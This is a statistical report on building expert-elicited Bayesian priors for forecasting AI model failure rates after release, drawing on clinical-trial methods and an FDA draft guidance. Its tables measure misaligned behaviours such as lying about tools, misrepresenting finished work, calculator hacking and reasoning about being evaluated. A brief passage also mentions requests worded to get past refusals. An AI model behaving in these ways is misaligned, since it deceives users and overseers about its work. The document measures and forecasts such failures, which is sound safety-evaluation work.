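Experts need practice with questions that ask for a number out of 100,000. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020), three specialists in motor neurone disease answered ten questions whose answers the researchers knew. One specialist's answers differed sharply from the others' only on the four questions that asked for a number out of 100,000 instead of a percentage. Their views moved closer after they talked. A facilitator could first have experts practice on a few unrelated failures whose rates are known.

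### How clinicians set the discount in the ODYSSEY trial

ODYSSEY compared the HIV drug dolutegravir with standard treatment in children. The main trial enrolled 707 children weighing at least 14 kg, and a later cohort added 85 smaller children, most under three years old. The data from these 85 alone would have given only a 20% chance of showing that dolutegravir was not much worse than standard treatment. Turner, Turkova and colleagues (2022), in *Borrowing information across patient subgroups in clinical trials*, therefore asked 13 pediatricians who treat HIV how much the older children's results should inform the analysis of the younger ones. They held the interviews in May 2019, before anyone had results from either group.

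In each interview, the clinician first imagined a very large trial in older children, in which treatment failed in 18% of those on standard care and dolutegravir lowered that figure by 5 percentage points. The interviewer then asked what true difference in younger children would be surprisingly large, and what difference would be surprising in the other direction. Finally, the clinician divided 100 counters between the inside and the outside of the range formed by these two answers, to show how likely it was to contain the truth. The interviewer did not ask for a best guess first, because people tend to anchor on one and make their range too narrow.

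In the second stage, clinicians answered these questions again for an imaginary trial in which the two treatments did equally well in older children. They found this harder to picture, but their answers were reasonably consistent with the first set.

In the third stage, the experts chose how much weight the older children's data should have in the combined analysis. The interviewer explained that sample size alone would give those data a weight of about 90%, and ignoring them would mean 0%. A spreadsheet showed the range that corresponded to each weight, in the same form as the ranges the experts had already given. The median choice was 78%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 75% to 84%.

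Later reviews describe the elicited quantity differently. Weru, Calderazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials*, call it a borrowing weight. Turner, Tweed and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian analysis in confirmatory clinical trials*, call it a prior for an interaction, meaning the difference between the treatment effects in the two groups. Each description fits part of the procedure. The first two stages concerned the interaction, but the analysis used the weight from the third, and the interviewer told the clinicians that it would. (One clinician trusted the original range more, so the statisticians converted that range to a weight.)

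The model connects the two quantities. If s₀ and s₁ are the standard errors for the older and younger children, and σ is the standard deviation of the interaction, the older children's weight is

[1/(s₀² + σ²)] / [1/(s₀² + σ²) + 1/s₁²]

A weight of 78% gives the 707 older children the influence of 301, because 301/(301 + 85) is 78%. The discount exponent is therefore 301/707, or 0.43, not 0.78. An analyst who entered 0.78 as the exponent would have counted the older children as 551.

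Amuge, Lugemwa and colleagues (2022), in *Once-daily dolutegravir-based antiretroviral therapy in infants and children living with HIV*, published the results for the younger children. The table gives the difference in treatment failure, in percentage points, with negative numbers favoring dolutegravir:

| Analysis | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Younger children alone | −18 | −36 to 2 |
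| With the elicited weight | −10 | −19 to −2 |
| All children pooled | −9 | −14 to −3 |

With data borrowed at the elicited weight, the trial showed that dolutegravir was better, whereas the younger children's data alone left a small chance that it was not. Borrowing also nearly halved the estimated benefit, and the trial can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

An earlier calculation by Turner, Turkova and colleagues shows how one expert's opinion can change a trial's conclusion. They invented results in which dolutegravir did slightly better in older children and worse in younger ones, then repeated the analysis with each clinician's weight. With the median weight, the upper limit was 8 points, within the trial's 10-point margin for calling dolutegravir "not much worse". With the most skeptical clinician's weight, the limit was 12 points, and the trial would have failed to show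 that dolutegravir was "not much worse".

Some features of the interviews could have influenced the weight. Eleven of the 13 clinicians were investigators in the trial. Eight had seen early data on drug levels in younger children, and Turner, Turkova and colleagues later thought it would have been better to show everyone these data. Clinicians also heard the figure of 90% just before choosing, which may have anchored their choice.

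On average, the clinicians expected a slightly larger benefit in younger children. The statisticians deliberately discarded this belief by fixing the mean of the interaction at zero, so that the clinicians' opinions could change only the weight. A forecaster of failure rates may want to keep such a belief. If experts have good reason to think that a test understates real failures, the forecaster can use that belief to set the mean in the log-ratio model.

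Before release, an AI developer has no counterpart to the 85 younger children, so the analyst can't ask experts for a relative weight. A similar question would be, "After how many turns of real use would you trust the real counts as much as the test?" The answer is the prior's effective sample size. If an expert says 5,000 turns and the converted test rate is 40 per 100,000, the prior is worth two failures. The analyst could then show the expert the implied 95% interval, about 5 to 111 per 100,000, and ask whether they accept it, much as ODYSSEY did with its spreadsheet.

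This kind of elicitation is still rare in medicine. Weru and colleagues' 2026 review included 12 phase II trials that discounted outside data by a fixed amount. Four of them explained why they chose that amount, and two of those four had asked experts.

### SHELF

ODYSSEY's statisticians interviewed clinicians one at a time and took the median, partly to prevent one or two confident people from dominating a group. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, brings the experts together to agree on a single distribution. Williams, Wilson and Wilson describe these steps:

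1. A facilitator trains the experts in probability, using a practice problem.
2. The experts tell the group about their expertise, their evidence and any stake they have in the result.
3. Each expert privately gives a minimum and maximum for the quantity, then a median and quartiles. Asking for the extremes early is meant to reduce anchoring and overconfidence.
4. The facilitator fits a distribution to each person's numbers and shows them all to the group.
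5. The experts discuss why they differ and agree on a distribution that a *rational impartial observer* would hold after hearing the discussion.
6. The facilitator explains what this distribution implies, and the group revises it until they accept the implications.

The impartial observer is useful when people can't agree or have something to gain. Two of the three motor neurone specialists had helped write the grant application for the trial they were assessing. An AI developer's staff may have a launch date or shares at stake, but they may also know the model better than anyone else. Excluding them would lose that knowledge, so it is better to add outside experts, have everyone declare their interests, and keep the private distributions from step 3. A reader can then see whether the staff were consistently more optimistic than the outside experts, and whether the discussion moved the group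 toward the staff's views.

Anchoring is harder to avoid because many staff will have seen the test results. The analyst can first interview those who haven't. The others can answer for two imaginary test rates, one much higher than the other, as the clinicians did in ODYSSEY. If their forecasts for real use barely change between the two, they are probably anchored on a number they already had in mind.

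The discussion in step 5 can also make a group too confident. In the motor neurone study, the SHELF distributions were usually narrower than those calculated by combining the experts' individual answers. The narrower distributions are justified if the experts learned something from each other, but their agreement adds little if they all relied on the same internal test report.

Wilson (2017), whom Williams, Wilson and Wilson cite, found error correlations of 0.67 or higher between experts in 93% of the elicitation studies examined. By the design-effect formula, the average of five experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.67 is about as accurate as the average of 1.4 independent experts. Adding more such experts can't raise that equivalent number above 1.5. An outsider with different evidence would therefore help more than another member of the same team.

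### Combining distributions that still differ

If the experts don't agree, the analyst has to combine their distributions by formula, and the choice of formula matters a great deal for rare failures. A *linear pool* takes a weighted average of the probabilities. A *logarithmic pool* raises each density to the power of its weight and multiplies the results.

Suppose one expert expects about 10 failures per 100,000, with a prior of Gamma(4, 40,000), and another expects about 1,000, with a prior of Gamma(4, 400). The second expert is more than 99.9% sure that the rate exceeds 100 per 100,000. A linear pool with equal weights gives a 50% chance of such a rate. The logarithmic pool averages the parameters to give Gamma(4, 20,200), which has a mean of 20 per 100,000 and only about a 3 in a million chance of a rate above 100.

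Huang (2025), in *LLM-Prior*, prefers the logarithmic pool because it gives the same result whether the experts update on new data before or after pooling. Williams, Wilson and Wilson prefer the linear pool because, in a logarithmic pool, one expert who gives a value zero probability rules it out for everyone. The linear pool is safer for a release decision because it keeps the pessimist's forecast in the prior. That prior is also a mixture, so the first observed counts will shift weight toward the expert whose forecast was closer.

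### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's *classical model* is a linear pool that weights experts by their performance on *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These three numbers define four bins, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. With N seed questions, let sₖ be the share of true answers that fell in bin k and pₖ the share that should have. The calibration statistic is

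T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

and the calibration score C is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T. It is the p-value for the hypothesis that the expert's probabilities are right, so a score near 1 is good.

The information score I rewards narrow distributions. Each question has a range that covers all the experts' numbers and the true answer, with an extra 10% on each side. If rᵢₖ is the share of question i's range that the expert's bin k covers, then

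I = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/rᵢₖ)

The expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below a cutoff. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the pooled distribution the best score when it is treated as another expert.

Suppose two experts answer ten questions. For one question, the range is 0 to 200 failures per 100,000. Expert A answers 10, 40 and 120, and expert B answers 30, 40 and 50. A's answers have an information score of 0.44 and B's have a score of 1.79. We assume these scores are typical of each expert's answers to all ten questions.

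| | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 94% |
| Expert B | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 | 1.79 | 6% |

B's answers are four times as informative, but five of the ten true answers fell outside B's 90% ranges, when only one should have. The calibration penalty outweighs the gain in information, and a cutoff of 0.05 would exclude B.

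### Whether the weights help

Evidence is mixed on whether such weights beat equal weights on new questions. According to Williams, Wilson and Wilson, Clemen (2008) found that the classical model gave more informative but less well-calibrated distributions than equal weighting, while Lin and Cheng (2009) found that the two performed about equally well. Several other studies found that equal weights performed as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse.

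Their own test used nine of the ten seed questions to set the weights and the tenth to score the result, taking each question in turn:

| Method | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Log score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
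| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

Pooling helped on most measures. The classical model had the most accurate medians but only matched equal weights on the quadratic score. SHELF did best on both measures that score the whole distribution, though the comparison favors it because the experts had already answered the same questions once and seen each other's answers. With three experts and ten questions, the ranking could easily differ in another study.

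The weights depended heavily on a few questions. One expert received no weight but would have received 45%, the largest share of the three, if the four questions with answers expressed out of 100,000 had been left out. Bolger and Rowe (2015), whom they cite, argue that ten questions are too few to tell whether someone is well calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

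For an AI developer with a handful of experts, weighting them equally is a sensible default. Seed questions are still worth asking because they show whether the whole panel is overconfident. If the panel's 90% ranges contain the true answer only half the time, the analyst should widen the prior regardless of the weights.

### Choosing seed questions

A developer that has released several models already has the material for seed questions. An analyst could tell the experts that a replay test of an earlier model found 29 harassment failures per 100,000 turns and ask what the production rate turned out to be. For GPT-5.2, the answer is 56. This closely resembles the real task, and the experts' answers show how good they are and whether they underestimate as the tests do.

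It is hard to find experts who don't already know the answers. Staff who worked on the earlier release may remember them, and anyone can look up rates that OpenAI has published. Quigley and colleagues (2018), cited by Williams, Wilson and Wilson, prefer questions about future events. For example, experts could forecast next month's failure rates for models already in use. The developer can wait a month for the results if it starts before the final tests.

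Seed questions from one release are unlikely to be independent. If a software fault makes every replay rate too low, a well-calibrated expert could be wrong about all nine categories of harmful content for the same reason. The classical model would treat this as nine separate errors.

Calleo found in simulations that such dependence can make the usual calibration test, with a nominal 5% error rate, reject up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts. In three real studies on political violence, terrorism and economics, 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The simplest correction divides T by a design effect, as for repeated replies to one prompt. With a design effect of 2, expert B's calibration score rises from 0.014 to 0.15 and B's weight from 6% to 39%. Calleo warns that this correction isn't enough by itself and recommends simulating dependent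 answers to see how often a calibrated expert would score as badly as the one being assessed.

Adding questions of the same kind soon stops helping. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least ρ, the effective number of questions stays below 3.684/ρ, so a correlation of 0.25 limits it to about 15. Three categories from each of six releases would therefore be better than 18 categories from a single release.

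### IDEA and the AI risk panels

The third protocol, IDEA, combines discussion with pooling by formula. Its name stands for its four steps:

- *Investigate*: each expert studies the evidence and privately gives a first estimate with reasons.
- *Discuss*: the experts see each other's estimates and talk about the evidence and the meaning of the question. They don't have to agree.
- *Estimate*: each expert privately gives a revised estimate.
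- *Aggregate*: the analyst combines the revised estimates mathematically.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, tried IDEA with cybersecurity experts. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), they studied what a model's score on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, implies about real attacks. They chose five puzzles that had taken the fastest human teams from 7 minutes to five and a half hours to solve. For each one, the experts assumed it was the hardest puzzle a model could solve and estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model would succeed in creating malware.

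The workshop lasted two hours. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half minutes to revise. On average, they put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. The 25% estimate for success without a model came from professional forecasters in another study.

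These estimates are hard to rely on. The researchers told the experts about the 25% before they started, which may have kept their answers close to it. Of 20 people invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two experts' answers after learning that they had misunderstood the question. The remaining experts still disagreed widely. There is also no obvious way to check the estimates, because nobody counts the criminal groups whose best model can solve one puzzle but not the next. A forecast of flags per 100,000 turns, by contrast, can be checked within weeks.

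*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses IDEA within a larger method that divides a risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage done. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each part. A computer then draws a random value from each part's distribution and combines the values, repeating this many thousands of times to produce a distribution for the total.

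The same approach can add uncertainty to the earlier example, in which requests for help with a dangerous substance cause a failure in 1 in 100 million turns. That rate is the product of how often users make such requests and how often the model fails on them. Suppose experts treat both numbers as medians, with a 90% range of a factor of 3 either way for the first and a factor of 10 for the second. If the two are independent and lognormal, the 90% range for the failure rate is a factor of 13 either way. The mean is 3.3 times the median because the high values pull it up. A developer expecting a billion turns should therefore plan for about 33 failures on average, rather than the 10 calculated from the median.

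Splitting the question lets a traffic analyst estimate the first part and a chemist the second. But multiplying their estimates assumes that their errors are unrelated. If users who ask for dangerous help also tend to phrase requests in ways that get past the model's refusals, the product of the two typical values will be too low.

Finding the experts may be harder than choosing a protocol. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 specialists, describes people who know the particular harm as the most valid source of estimates, but a scarce one. General forecasters can only partly replace them. Language models are a third option, but the paper describes their calibration as an unresolved problem.

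### Language models as simulated experts

Murray, Barrett and colleagues also propose using language models as estimators, once the models' answers have been compared with those of human experts. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). Lorenz and Fritz gave one model five expert personas and asked each for an estimate with reasons. In the full version of their method, another copy of the model summarizes the answers without names, and the personas then revise their estimates, as human panels do in the older Delphi method.

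To test accuracy, they removed one AI agent's result from a table of published success rates on a cybersecurity benchmark and had the personas predict it, without the revision round. Across three benchmarks, predictions from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true results at 0.91 to 0.98. The predictions were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents.

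They also repeated the 2025 Cybench workshop and two studies, one of ransomware risk and one of sea-level rise. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, because nobody knows whether the human panels were right, and because the models and people in the Cybench comparison started from the same 25% figure.

Forecasting results for an unreleased model is harder than the forecasting in these tests. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlations on two benchmarks fell below zero, and most of the accuracy returned only when they revealed the agents' names. The predictions apparently relied on information the model already had about named systems, and it will have little about one that isn't public. On one benchmark, the largest error was for an agent that did better than any in the table,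 as new releases usually do. An error of five percentage points is small when success rates range widely, but it is more than a hundred times a deployment failure rate of 40 per 100,000.

Simulated experts are also overconfident. The personas' ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) found greater overconfidence in 11 models asked for population statistics, such as the share of Americans with a given health condition. The models' 95% intervals contained the truth between 9% and 44% of the time. Larger models did better, but more reasoning time didn't consistently help. In a small trial, web search made the estimates worse overall.

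The errors on American health statistics were also mostly in one direction. The models' median estimate was 18%, while the true median was 40%, so averaging more models may not cancel out their errors. The models did well on conditions that were rare, so the underestimates don't show that they would underestimate a rare failure.

Turning an expert's words into a distribution can misstate what the expert believes. Huang told Google's Gemini 2.5 that someone was "quite confident" a coin was fair and asked for a Beta prior. Gemini chose Beta(5, 5), which carries as much information as ten flips and gives a 95% interval of 21% to 79% for the chance of heads. Many people would mean a much narrower range by "quite confident", so a human expert should give the numbers directly.

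Hobor and colleagues corrected most of the overconfidence with *conformal prediction*. On questions with known answers, they divided the size of each error by the width of the model's stated interval. They then used a high quantile of those ratios to widen the intervals on new questions. In most cases, the corrected intervals contained the true answer close to 95% of the time.

An analyst could do the same with seed questions, preferably using logarithms of failure rates so that no interval extends below zero. The analyst needs at least 19 known answers to guarantee 95% coverage, and with exactly 19 the correction depends on the single worst miss. The guarantee also assumes that the new question is of the same kind as the old ones, so it wouldn't hold for a first release with new tools if every seed question came from ordinary chat.

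Five personas running on one model share its training and probably many of its errors, so the analyst should give them together no more weight than something close to one expert when pooling them with people. The personas may be more useful for testing the questionnaire. Lorenz and Fritz found a consistent gap between their simulated panel and the human panel on ransomware, and they used the written reasons to find an ambiguity in the question. When they reworded it and ran the panel again, the simulated estimates became consistent. A developer could check a draft questionnaire for such ambiguities before giving it to specialists.

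## Building, checking and recording one complete prior

OpenAI's replay test predicted that GPT-5.4 would produce hateful output in ordinary use at a rate of 25.1 per 100,000 turns. Williams and colleagues fixed this forecast after the release but before they looked at the outcomes, so it suits a worked example, although a real release decision would have needed it weeks earlier. Everything else in the calculation comes from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Because the outcomes are now public, repeating the exercise demonstrates the method but is not a fair test of it.

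### The prior for hateful output

In the 18 earlier comparisons, the deployment failure rate was typically 1.375 times the replay rate. Multiplying 25.1 by this factor gives a median forecast of 34.5 per 100,000.

The logs of the 18 ratios had a standard deviation of 0.595. This already includes the chance variation in an average pair of counts, so the new replay count needs no separate allowance. The factor of 1.375 is also uncertain, because it is an average of only 18 ratios. Allowing for that multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + 1/18), to 0.611. The 90% interval extends by a factor of e^(1.645 × 0.611), or 2.73, on either side of the median, from 13 to 94 per 100,000.

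This forecast is lognormal, meaning that the log of the rate follows a normal distribution. A Gamma prior is easier to update. One worth three failures has almost the same spread on the log scale (0.63), and the lognormal's mean is 41.6 per 100,000, so the second parameter is 3/0.000416, or about 7,200. The prior is therefore

Gamma(3, 7,200)

with a mean of 42 per 100,000 and a 90% interval of 11 to 87. Its effective sample size is 7,200 turns. The conversion thins the upper tail a little: the chance of a rate above 94 is 3.5% under the Gamma prior and 5% under the lognormal.

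Over the first million turns, the prior predicts 417 hateful replies on average, with a 90% range of about 110 to 880.

The actual rate was 39.0 per 100,000 turns, close to the middle of the prior. It was 1.55 times the uncorrected replay rate and 1.13 times the corrected median.

### The same recipe for all 20 categories

One good forecast could be luck. Applying the same factor and spread to every category that OpenAI tracked gives these results, in failures per 100,000 turns:

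| Failure | Replay | 90% interval | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 36.5 | 18–137 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 5.3–40 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.1 | 1.6–12 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 2.8–21 | 3.7 |
| Violence | 11.5 | 5.8–43 | 13.7 |
| Help with nonviolent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 6.0–45 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 4.0–30 | 12.3 |
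| Sexual content | 92.1 | 46–346 | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.7–4.9 | 4.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 8.0–60 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 13–94 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 64–478 | 322.3 |
| **Calculator hacking** | **1.7** | **0.9–6.4** | **35.2** |
| Concealing uncertainty | 339.0 | 171–1,274 | 246.8 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 15.4 | 7.8–58 | 34.5 |
| Misrepresenting finished work | 281.2 | 142–1,057 | 259.1 |
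| Claiming to work in the background | 12.1 | 6.1–45 | 8.3 |
| Reasoning that it is in an evaluation | 2.7 | 1.4–10 | 2.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 11–85 | 17.6 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 100–745 | 206.8 |

Nineteen of the 20 actual rates fall inside their 90% intervals, and 10 fall inside their 50% intervals. This is about what we would expect from well-calibrated intervals, but 20 cases are too few to show that these intervals are well calibrated. Even if the categories were independent, 19 out of 20 would be compatible with a true coverage as low as 75%, and the categories aren't fully independent, because they share a grader and pipeline.

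The result doesn't depend much on the sample sizes. A stricter check uses the smaller spread of 0.45, which excludes sampling noise, and then adds noise for each category separately. With 186,000 replayed turns (the size inferred for the earlier replays) and 700,000 graded production turns, the score is again 19. Emotional reliance is close to its upper limit. Emotional reliance and extremism would fall outside their limits only if the replay were so large that chance hardly affected its counts.

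The correction factor did less well than the intervals. It reduced the median error from 1.55-fold to 1.26-fold in the 11 harmful-content categories, but raised it from 1.37-fold to 1.77-fold in the nine categories of misaligned behavior, because replay did not generally underestimate those failures. All 18 ratios used to estimate the factor came from harmful content. A developer with matched rates for misaligned behavior should estimate a separate factor and spread for it.

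### The miss on calculator hacking

The actual rate of calculator hacking was more than five times the upper limit of its interval. This failure happens only when the model uses its browser tool, so a replay environment that handles tools badly can make it almost disappear. Hateful output depends much less on tools. The spread of 0.595 describes the error in replay estimates when the environment mostly works. No amount of extra data on harassment or violence would have shown how large that error is when a tool is broken.

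A robust mixture prior would have helped, but a developer relying on it would still have been surprised. Suppose the analyst gives 80% weight to the replay-based prior, Gamma(3, 106,000), which has a mean of 2.8 per 100,000, and 20% to Gamma(0.5, 4,500), a much vaguer prior. The vaguer prior has a mean of 11 per 100,000, the rate at which GPT-5.2 did the same thing in production. The mixture raises the chance of a rate above 35 from almost zero to 1.5%. But the upper limit of its 90% interval is still only 15, and weighting the two components equally would raise that limit only to 30.

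The mixture recovers much faster after release. At the actual rate, the first 10,000 turns would produce three or four failures. Four failures would cut the weight on the replay-based component from 80% to 7% and raise the posterior mean to 29 per 100,000. Without the vague component, the posterior mean would be 6 per 100,000.

In *Qualify-Then-Borrow*, Pan (2026) argues that analysts should repair known faults in outside data, or exclude the data if they can't, before using a statistical method to set how much to borrow. One of Pan's simulated trials borrowed data from 250 outside patients whose records wrongly counted 20% of treatment failures as successes. With full pooling, 95% intervals contained the true treatment effect only 60.8% of the time. A robust mixture raised this coverage to 91.8%, but the estimated effect was still 4.8 percentage points too low. Excluding the outside data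 gave 95.3% coverage and almost no bias.

Pan also built two outside data sets with the same distribution of outcomes, only one of which was soundly measured. The mixture treated them alike, as any method that uses only outcomes must. An analyst has to know how the data were collected to tell them apart.

The developer can check a replay test for faults by having the current model replay its own conversations, as Williams and colleagues did to isolate environment errors. For hateful output, they report that GPT-5.2 had a rate of 14.3 in replay and 17.8 in production, so that part of the system worked fairly well. If the replayed rate for calculator hacking were far below GPT-5.2's production rate of 11, the developer should repair the browser tool or drop the forecast.

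### Checking the prior before launch

The simplest check, done before considering any decisions, is a *prior predictive check*. The analyst draws a failure rate from the prior, draws a count of failures at that rate, and repeats this many times to see what data the prior implies. For 100,000 turns, Gamma(3, 7,200) puts about 90% of the counts for hateful output between 10 and 89. The last three models would have produced about 11, 38 and 18, so the prior is plausible, if somewhat high. A flat Beta(1, 1) prior would fail this check because its average count is 50,000 hateful replies.

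The check would also have raised a warning about calculator hacking. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 was well above the interval of 0.9 to 6.4, so either the new model was much better or something was wrong with the replay. The previous rates for lying about tools and reasoning about being in an evaluation were also outside their new intervals, and the replay forecasts were right in both cases. Such a warning is therefore a reason to investigate, but doesn't by itself justify discarding the forecast.

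Next comes sensitivity to the discount. Suppose the developer will release the model only if it is at least 95% sure that hateful output occurs fewer than 100 times per 100,000 turns. Keeping the prior mean at 41.7 and changing only the amount of information gives:

| Effective failure count | Prior | 90% interval, per 100,000 | Chance of a rate above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Gamma(10, 24,000) | 23–65 | 0.04% |
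| 5 | Gamma(5, 12,000) | 16–76 | 0.8% |
| 3 | Gamma(3, 7,200) | 11–87 | 2.5% |
| 2 | Gamma(2, 4,800) | 7–99 | 4.8% |
| 1 | Gamma(1, 2,400) | 2–125 | 9.1% |

The release passes if the prior carries as much information as three observed failures, but fails if it carries only as much as one. A *tipping-point analysis* finds the point between them where the decision changes. The analyst then judges whether a reasonable person could hold a prior on the other side of that point.

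*Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* (Best, Price and colleagues, 2021) used one to study mepolizumab, a drug for severe asthma. The trial had 551 adults but only 25 adolescents. The drug halved the rate of asthma attacks in adults. In adolescents the rate was 0.67 times that on placebo, but the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 2.68, a range that includes both a large benefit and serious harm.

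They built a robust mixture prior for the adolescents from the adult result and a vague component centered on no effect, and varied the weight on the adult component from 0 to 1. They counted the drug as effective if the whole 95% interval for the rate ratio was below 1:

| Weight on adult data | Rate ratio in adolescents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.18–2.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.32–1.44 |
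| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.36–1.23 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.37–0.99 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.39–0.65 |

The tipping point is between 0.65 and 0.70. A doctor who, before seeing the adolescents' results, was at least 70% confident that the drug works similarly in both groups should accept that it works in adolescents. Best and colleagues think the biology of the disease justifies that much confidence. They also tried invented results to see whether the method could yield a negative answer. If adolescents on the drug had suffered 1.25 times as many attacks as those on placebo, the required weight would have been 0.95.

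Like any mixture weight, the tipping point of 0.70 depends on the vague component, which was extremely wide in this analysis, with a variance of 12.4 on the log scale. With a variance of 1, which still allows anything from a sevenfold reduction in attacks to a sevenfold increase, the tipping point moves to about 0.88.

For hateful output, the release would be blocked if the effective failure count fell to about 1.9. If the replay covered 186,000 turns, there were about 46 failures, so the discount exponent would have to fall from 0.064 to 0.041 to reach that count.

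Two other checks show that this margin is narrow. The original lognormal forecast gives a 4.1% chance of a rate above 100, and that chance rises above 5% once the spread exceeds 0.63, which is well within the estimate's margin of error. The Gamma prior would also fail the test if the correction factor were 1.57 instead of 1.375, a difference of about one standard error. A careful developer would describe this as a marginal pass and perhaps begin with a limited rollout.

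### What to record

*Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, a draft guidance issued by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in January 2026, is the closest regulatory model for documenting such a prior. It is for companies that use Bayesian methods to show that a medicine works. It does not govern AI, and its recommendations aren't binding even on drug companies. But the problem is similar, because drug companies want to borrow evidence from earlier trials and have an incentive to choose whatever evidence helps them.

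FDA asks companies to specify and justify the prior in the trial protocol. They should describe every source they used or excluded, with reasons, and include contrary evidence. They should justify the discount, quantify the prior's influence, for example by its effective sample size, and plan sensitivity analyses with other reasonable priors. They should also explain how the analysis will handle *prior-data conflict*, where the observed data are notably inconsistent with the prior. FDA sees an advantage in settling the borrowing method before anyone knows the results of the trials to be borrowed. A developer could likewise set its correction factor and discount before running the replay test.

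The FDA describes the weight in a mixture prior as the probability that a data source applies. A record should state both this weight and the prior's vague component.

In the guidance, FDA also asks for *operating characteristics*, meaning how often the whole procedure would reach the right conclusion. Companies usually estimate these by simulation. They draw true values from a *design prior*, generate data from them, and analyze the data with the *analysis prior*, which they will use in the real trial. The two priors can differ, and FDA recommends including design priors with pessimistic assumptions.

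The release rule above is simple enough to calculate directly. The 95th percentile of the Gamma prior is 3.48 times the replay rate, so the rule approves any model whose replay rate is below 28.7 per 100,000. The table shows how often this happens for three true deployment rates, if the log of the rate ratio has a standard deviation of 0.595 around the typical value:

| True rate, per 100,000 | Typical ratio 1.38 | Typical ratio 2.5 | Typical ratio 21 |
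|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 51% approved | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 6% | 29% | 99.9% |
| 200 | 0.3% | 4% | 97% |

If the next replay behaves like the earlier ones, the rule would reject a model as good as GPT-5.4 about half the time and would almost never approve one with twice the permitted rate. If the replay has a fault as bad as the one in calculator hacking, the rule approves nearly everything, which a developer would miss by simulating only the first column.

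In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) answers the complaint that priors are subjective by pointing out that conventional trials also depend on guesses, such as the expected event rate used to choose the sample size. The analysis rarely treats those guesses as uncertain, whereas a written prior gives critics something specific to dispute. A release decision made without a stated forecast also depends on unstated guesses.

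For hateful output, a pre-launch record in the style of the guidance could read as follows:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Hate flags per 100,000 consumer ChatGPT turns in the second and third weeks after release, with the grader's version and prompt |
| Sources used | Replay of GPT-5.2's conversations (25.1); 18 earlier pairs of replay and production rates |
| Sources left out | Calibrated adversarial suite (18.6), because three releases can't support the fitted line; GPT-5.2's production rate (17.9), because it ignores what is new in the model. Both point to a lower rate |
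| Correction and discount | Factor of 1.375 and spread of 0.595, from harmful-content categories only |
| Prior | Gamma(3, 7,200), with an effective sample size of 7,200 turns or three failures |
| Release rule | At least 95% sure that the rate is below 100; the prior gives 97.5% |
| Operating characteristics | The table of approval rates, including the faulty-replay case |
| Tipping points | An effective failure count of 1.9, or a correction factor of 1.57 |
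| Prior-data conflict | Investigate if the first 100,000 turns bring fewer than 10 flags or more than 89 |
| Reproduction | Code, software versions, random seeds, date, and who had already seen any production data |

After a trial, the FDA expects the company to report the results under priors with different degrees of borrowing and to assess any conflict between the priors and the data. For GPT-5.4, a rate of 39.0 per 100,000 over 700,000 turns is about 273 hateful replies. Updating the prior with these counts gives a posterior of Gamma(276, 707,200), with a mean of 39 per 100,000. Every prior in the sensitivity table gives the same posterior mean.
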